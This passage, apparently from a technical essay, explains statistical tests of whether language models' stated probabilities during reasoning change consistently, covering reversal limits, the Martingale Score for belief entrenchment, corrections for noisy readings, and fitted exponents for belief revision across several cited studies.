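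q ≤ 0.02/0.98, or about 2%

The limit is 11% at 90% confidence and 0.1% at 99.9% confidence. In an essay on AI risk, Carlsmith gives the general rule that you should never think it more than 10% likely that one of your probabilities will later grow tenfold.

The check uses traces on many separate questions and counts those in which the first answer to reach 98% later falls to 2% or less. If the beliefs are sound, six or more such reversals in 100 traces would occur less than 2% of the time.

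Suppose a scorer starts 100 traces with 98% confidence in an answer, and in ten of them it ends with 98% confidence in a different answer. If the later beliefs are right 98% of the time, the first answer was wrong in about ten traces, so the scorer should have given it about 90%. If the first beliefs were right 98% of the time, the first answer was wrong in only two traces, so at most two of the ten reversals were justified and the later confidence should have been at most 20%. The check shows that at least one of the two confidences is wrong, but not which one.

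A consistent reasoner would produce the three pivots in the wavering trace at the start of this section in at most one of 49³ (117,649) cases, because each pivot begins from a new belief of 98%. Augenblick and Rabin's bound on total movement is less sensitive but also rejects the trace as inconsistent. For an answer that starts at 25%, their formula gives at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.35, and B's total is 2.88. These figures assume that nobody chose the trace from thousands of others because it wavered.

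Noisy readings, like those in Ling's clinical study, can fail the check too, so repeated readings are needed before blaming the reasoning.

### When a belief predicts its own next change

The opposite fault is to become steadily more attached to an initial opinion. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, call this *belief entrenchment* and measure it with a regression:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ · prior belief

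The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero for a consistent reasoner. A score of 0.1 means that a belief that starts ten percentage points above another rises by one percentage point more on average. Positive scores indicate entrenchment, and negative scores indicate that beliefs tend to move back from the extremes.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on event forecasts, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. The models either reasoned alone or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and estimated the model's belief at each step.

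When models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average per step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Telling models to think critically barely lowered the average, from 0.075 with no special prompt to 0.072. In debates about forecasts, none of the 18 scores was distinguishable from zero.

Greater entrenchment was also associated with worse forecasts. With solo reasoning, a score of 0.04 corresponded to forecasts less accurate than always answering 50%. The study did not find this link for paper decisions, perhaps because acceptance is a noisy standard of truth.

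Because the judge rates only what the model has written, its ratings could have another explanation. A model may hold a firm view from the start but begin its text with neutral background. The judge would then record a slight leaning that grows as the model states its view, although the view never changed. The judge's ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human readers, but the text could mislead people in the same way.

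The score can also miss some faults. If every belief rose by five points whatever its starting value, β₀ would absorb the drift and the score would be zero. For saturated scorers, the score mostly reflects how often they pivot. If a scorer always gives an answer either 98% or 2% and pivots from one to the other at one step in ten, beliefs at 98% fall by 9.6 points on average and beliefs at 2% rise by 9.6, so the score is −0.2, or minus twice the pivot rate.

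### Noise that looks like overreaction

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to models that receive real data. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments over ten rounds, for example picking the solvent and temperature for a chemical reaction. After each round they saw the results, taken from existing datasets. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated the probability that each option belonged to the best combination.

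Noise in the readings makes a rational agent appear to overreact, a bias that Claude Opus 4.8 found during a bug search for the study. If a reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, as if the agent were correcting an extreme belief. With noise of variance σ² and true beliefs of variance V, a rational agent's Martingale Score becomes −σ²/(V + σ²) instead of zero. Its excess movement rises by 2σ² per step, as Augenblick and Rabin had already shown.

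To correct the score, the researchers brought in the reading from one step earlier, b₀. If b₁ is the prior belief and b₂ the next one, the corrected score is

covariance(b₂ − b₁, b₀) / covariance(b₁, b₀)

The error in b₀ is unrelated to the errors in b₁ and b₂, so it no longer biases the result. Two consecutive changes share the reading between them, and an error in that reading pushes one change up and the other down. To correct excess movement, they multiplied consecutive changes together to estimate the noise, then subtracted that estimate.

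They checked both corrections on 300 simulated campaigns by a rational agent with noisy readings.

| Test | Uncorrected | Corrected | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | −0.035 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Excess movement per step | 0.024 | −0.001 | 0 |

The real models still overreacted after correction. Excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score was negative at every step, whether the prompt named the chemicals, hid their names or disguised the task as an abstract puzzle. Beliefs moved about three times as much on the first update as on later ones.

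This result does not contradict He and colleagues, whose models mostly reasoned without new data. A model may well strengthen its existing opinion when it reasons without new data and still overreact when it receives some. Independent noise cannot explain the entrenchment they found, because it lowers the Martingale Score.

The correction for excess movement is risky with a saturated scorer because it treats every reversal as noise. In the last three steps of the wavering trace, movement is 1.88 per step with no reduction in uncertainty. The correction would put the noise at 3.76 per step and the excess at −1.88, which looks like entrenchment. A safer method is to read each belief twice from the same text and subtract the average squared difference between the two readings. If the errors are independent, that average equals the 2σ² that noise adds.

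### An exponent for belief revision

The tests so far do not require knowing how strong the evidence was. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *The α-Law of Observable Belief Revision in Large Language Model Inference*, instead assume a strength and ask whether models respond to it in proportion. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 stated probabilities for candidate answers to questions from four benchmarks, saw the result of an automatic check, and stated their probabilities again. The researchers then fitted an exponent α, which in terms of log-odds gives:

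new log-odds = α · (old log-odds + weight of evidence)

Bayes' rule corresponds to α = 1. α averaged 1.163 across the eight pairs of model and benchmark, which the paper describes as close to Bayesian but slightly overconfident.

That description depends heavily on how strong the check is assumed to be as evidence. Farmer and colleagues assumed that it gives the correct answer 90% and divides the rest among the other answers, which yields an α of 1.028 when all the data are pooled. With the same beliefs, α is 1.455 if the correct answer gets only 51% and 0.700 if it gets 99%. The models may therefore have overreacted or underreacted, depending on how much they should have trusted the check.

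*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* avoids this assumption by calculating the strength of the evidence from the probabilities the model itself assigns to the evidence's wording. All the models it tested underreacted. In the ten it tabulates, log-odds moved by 0.30 to 0.48 of the expected amount, and larger models generally came closer to the full amount. The models had no instruction tuning and at most about 15 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

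Farmer and colleagues also had GPT-4 revise its beliefs seven times on each of 198 science questions, with simulated feedback. The exponent α fell from 0.84 to 0.54, which they regard as reassuring because errors then shrink instead of growing. But an exponent below 1 weakens well-founded beliefs too. With two possible answers and α = 0.54, an uninformative observation would lower a belief of 98% to 89%. Some of the fall in α may still be sensible, because repeated feedback on the same question is partly redundant.

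### Does reasoning count as evidence?

A serious objection to using these tests on a chain of thought is that Bayes' rule describes how to respond to new data, and a model working through a calculation receives none. An ideal Bayesian would already know every consequence of what it knows, so it would never give the answer to a sum a 60% probability and then raise it to 98% after doing the working. On this view, a model can fail the tests without being irrational.

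He et al. treat reasoning as belief updating anyway, comparing it to a person thinking hard about a problem. One could defend this by holding reasoners of limited ability to a weaker standard. A comment on the forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* suggests that such a reasoner would remove only the patterns in its beliefs that it can compute. A straight-line relation between a belief and its next change is among the simplest patterns. However, it is visible only across many questions, and a model working on one question doesn't have access to the others.

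A better reply is that the tests need not rely on Bayes' rule. We can derive the 2% limit by assuming that when the scorer first gives an answer 98%, it is right 98% of the time, and that the same holds when it later gives a different answer 98%. If reversals are too common, at least one of these assumptions is false, whether the belief changed because of a document, a calculation or for no good reason. The objection may therefore show that the model's changes of belief aren't irrational, but it doesn't show that the scorer's probabilities are accurate.

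In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a case with no evidence and hardly any reasoning, in which Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly answered the same multiple-choice question with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. When the prompt already contained five answers the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared. At least some violations therefore depend on how the researcher asks the question.

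The strength of the objection also depends on how we measure the belief. Forced answers are not guaranteed to pass the tests. A forced answer halfway through a calculation may be little more than a guess, and if it fails the tests, its probability is a poor forecast of what the model will conclude.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's chance of reaching the correct answer by sampling 128 continuations from each point in its reasoning. If the trace and the continuations come from the same model with the same settings, the true chance at each point equals the average of the chances after each possible next step, weighted by how likely the model is to take that step. The true probabilities are therefore a martingale by construction, so passing the tests is not evidence of good reasoning. A failure points to sampling noise or a mismatch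 in settings.

A predictable drift in beliefs can also come from a biased choice of traces. Bachmann and colleagues prove that among traces that end correctly, the chance of success rises on average with every token. A researcher who discards the failures will therefore find a predictable upward drift, even though the beliefs across all the traces are consistent.
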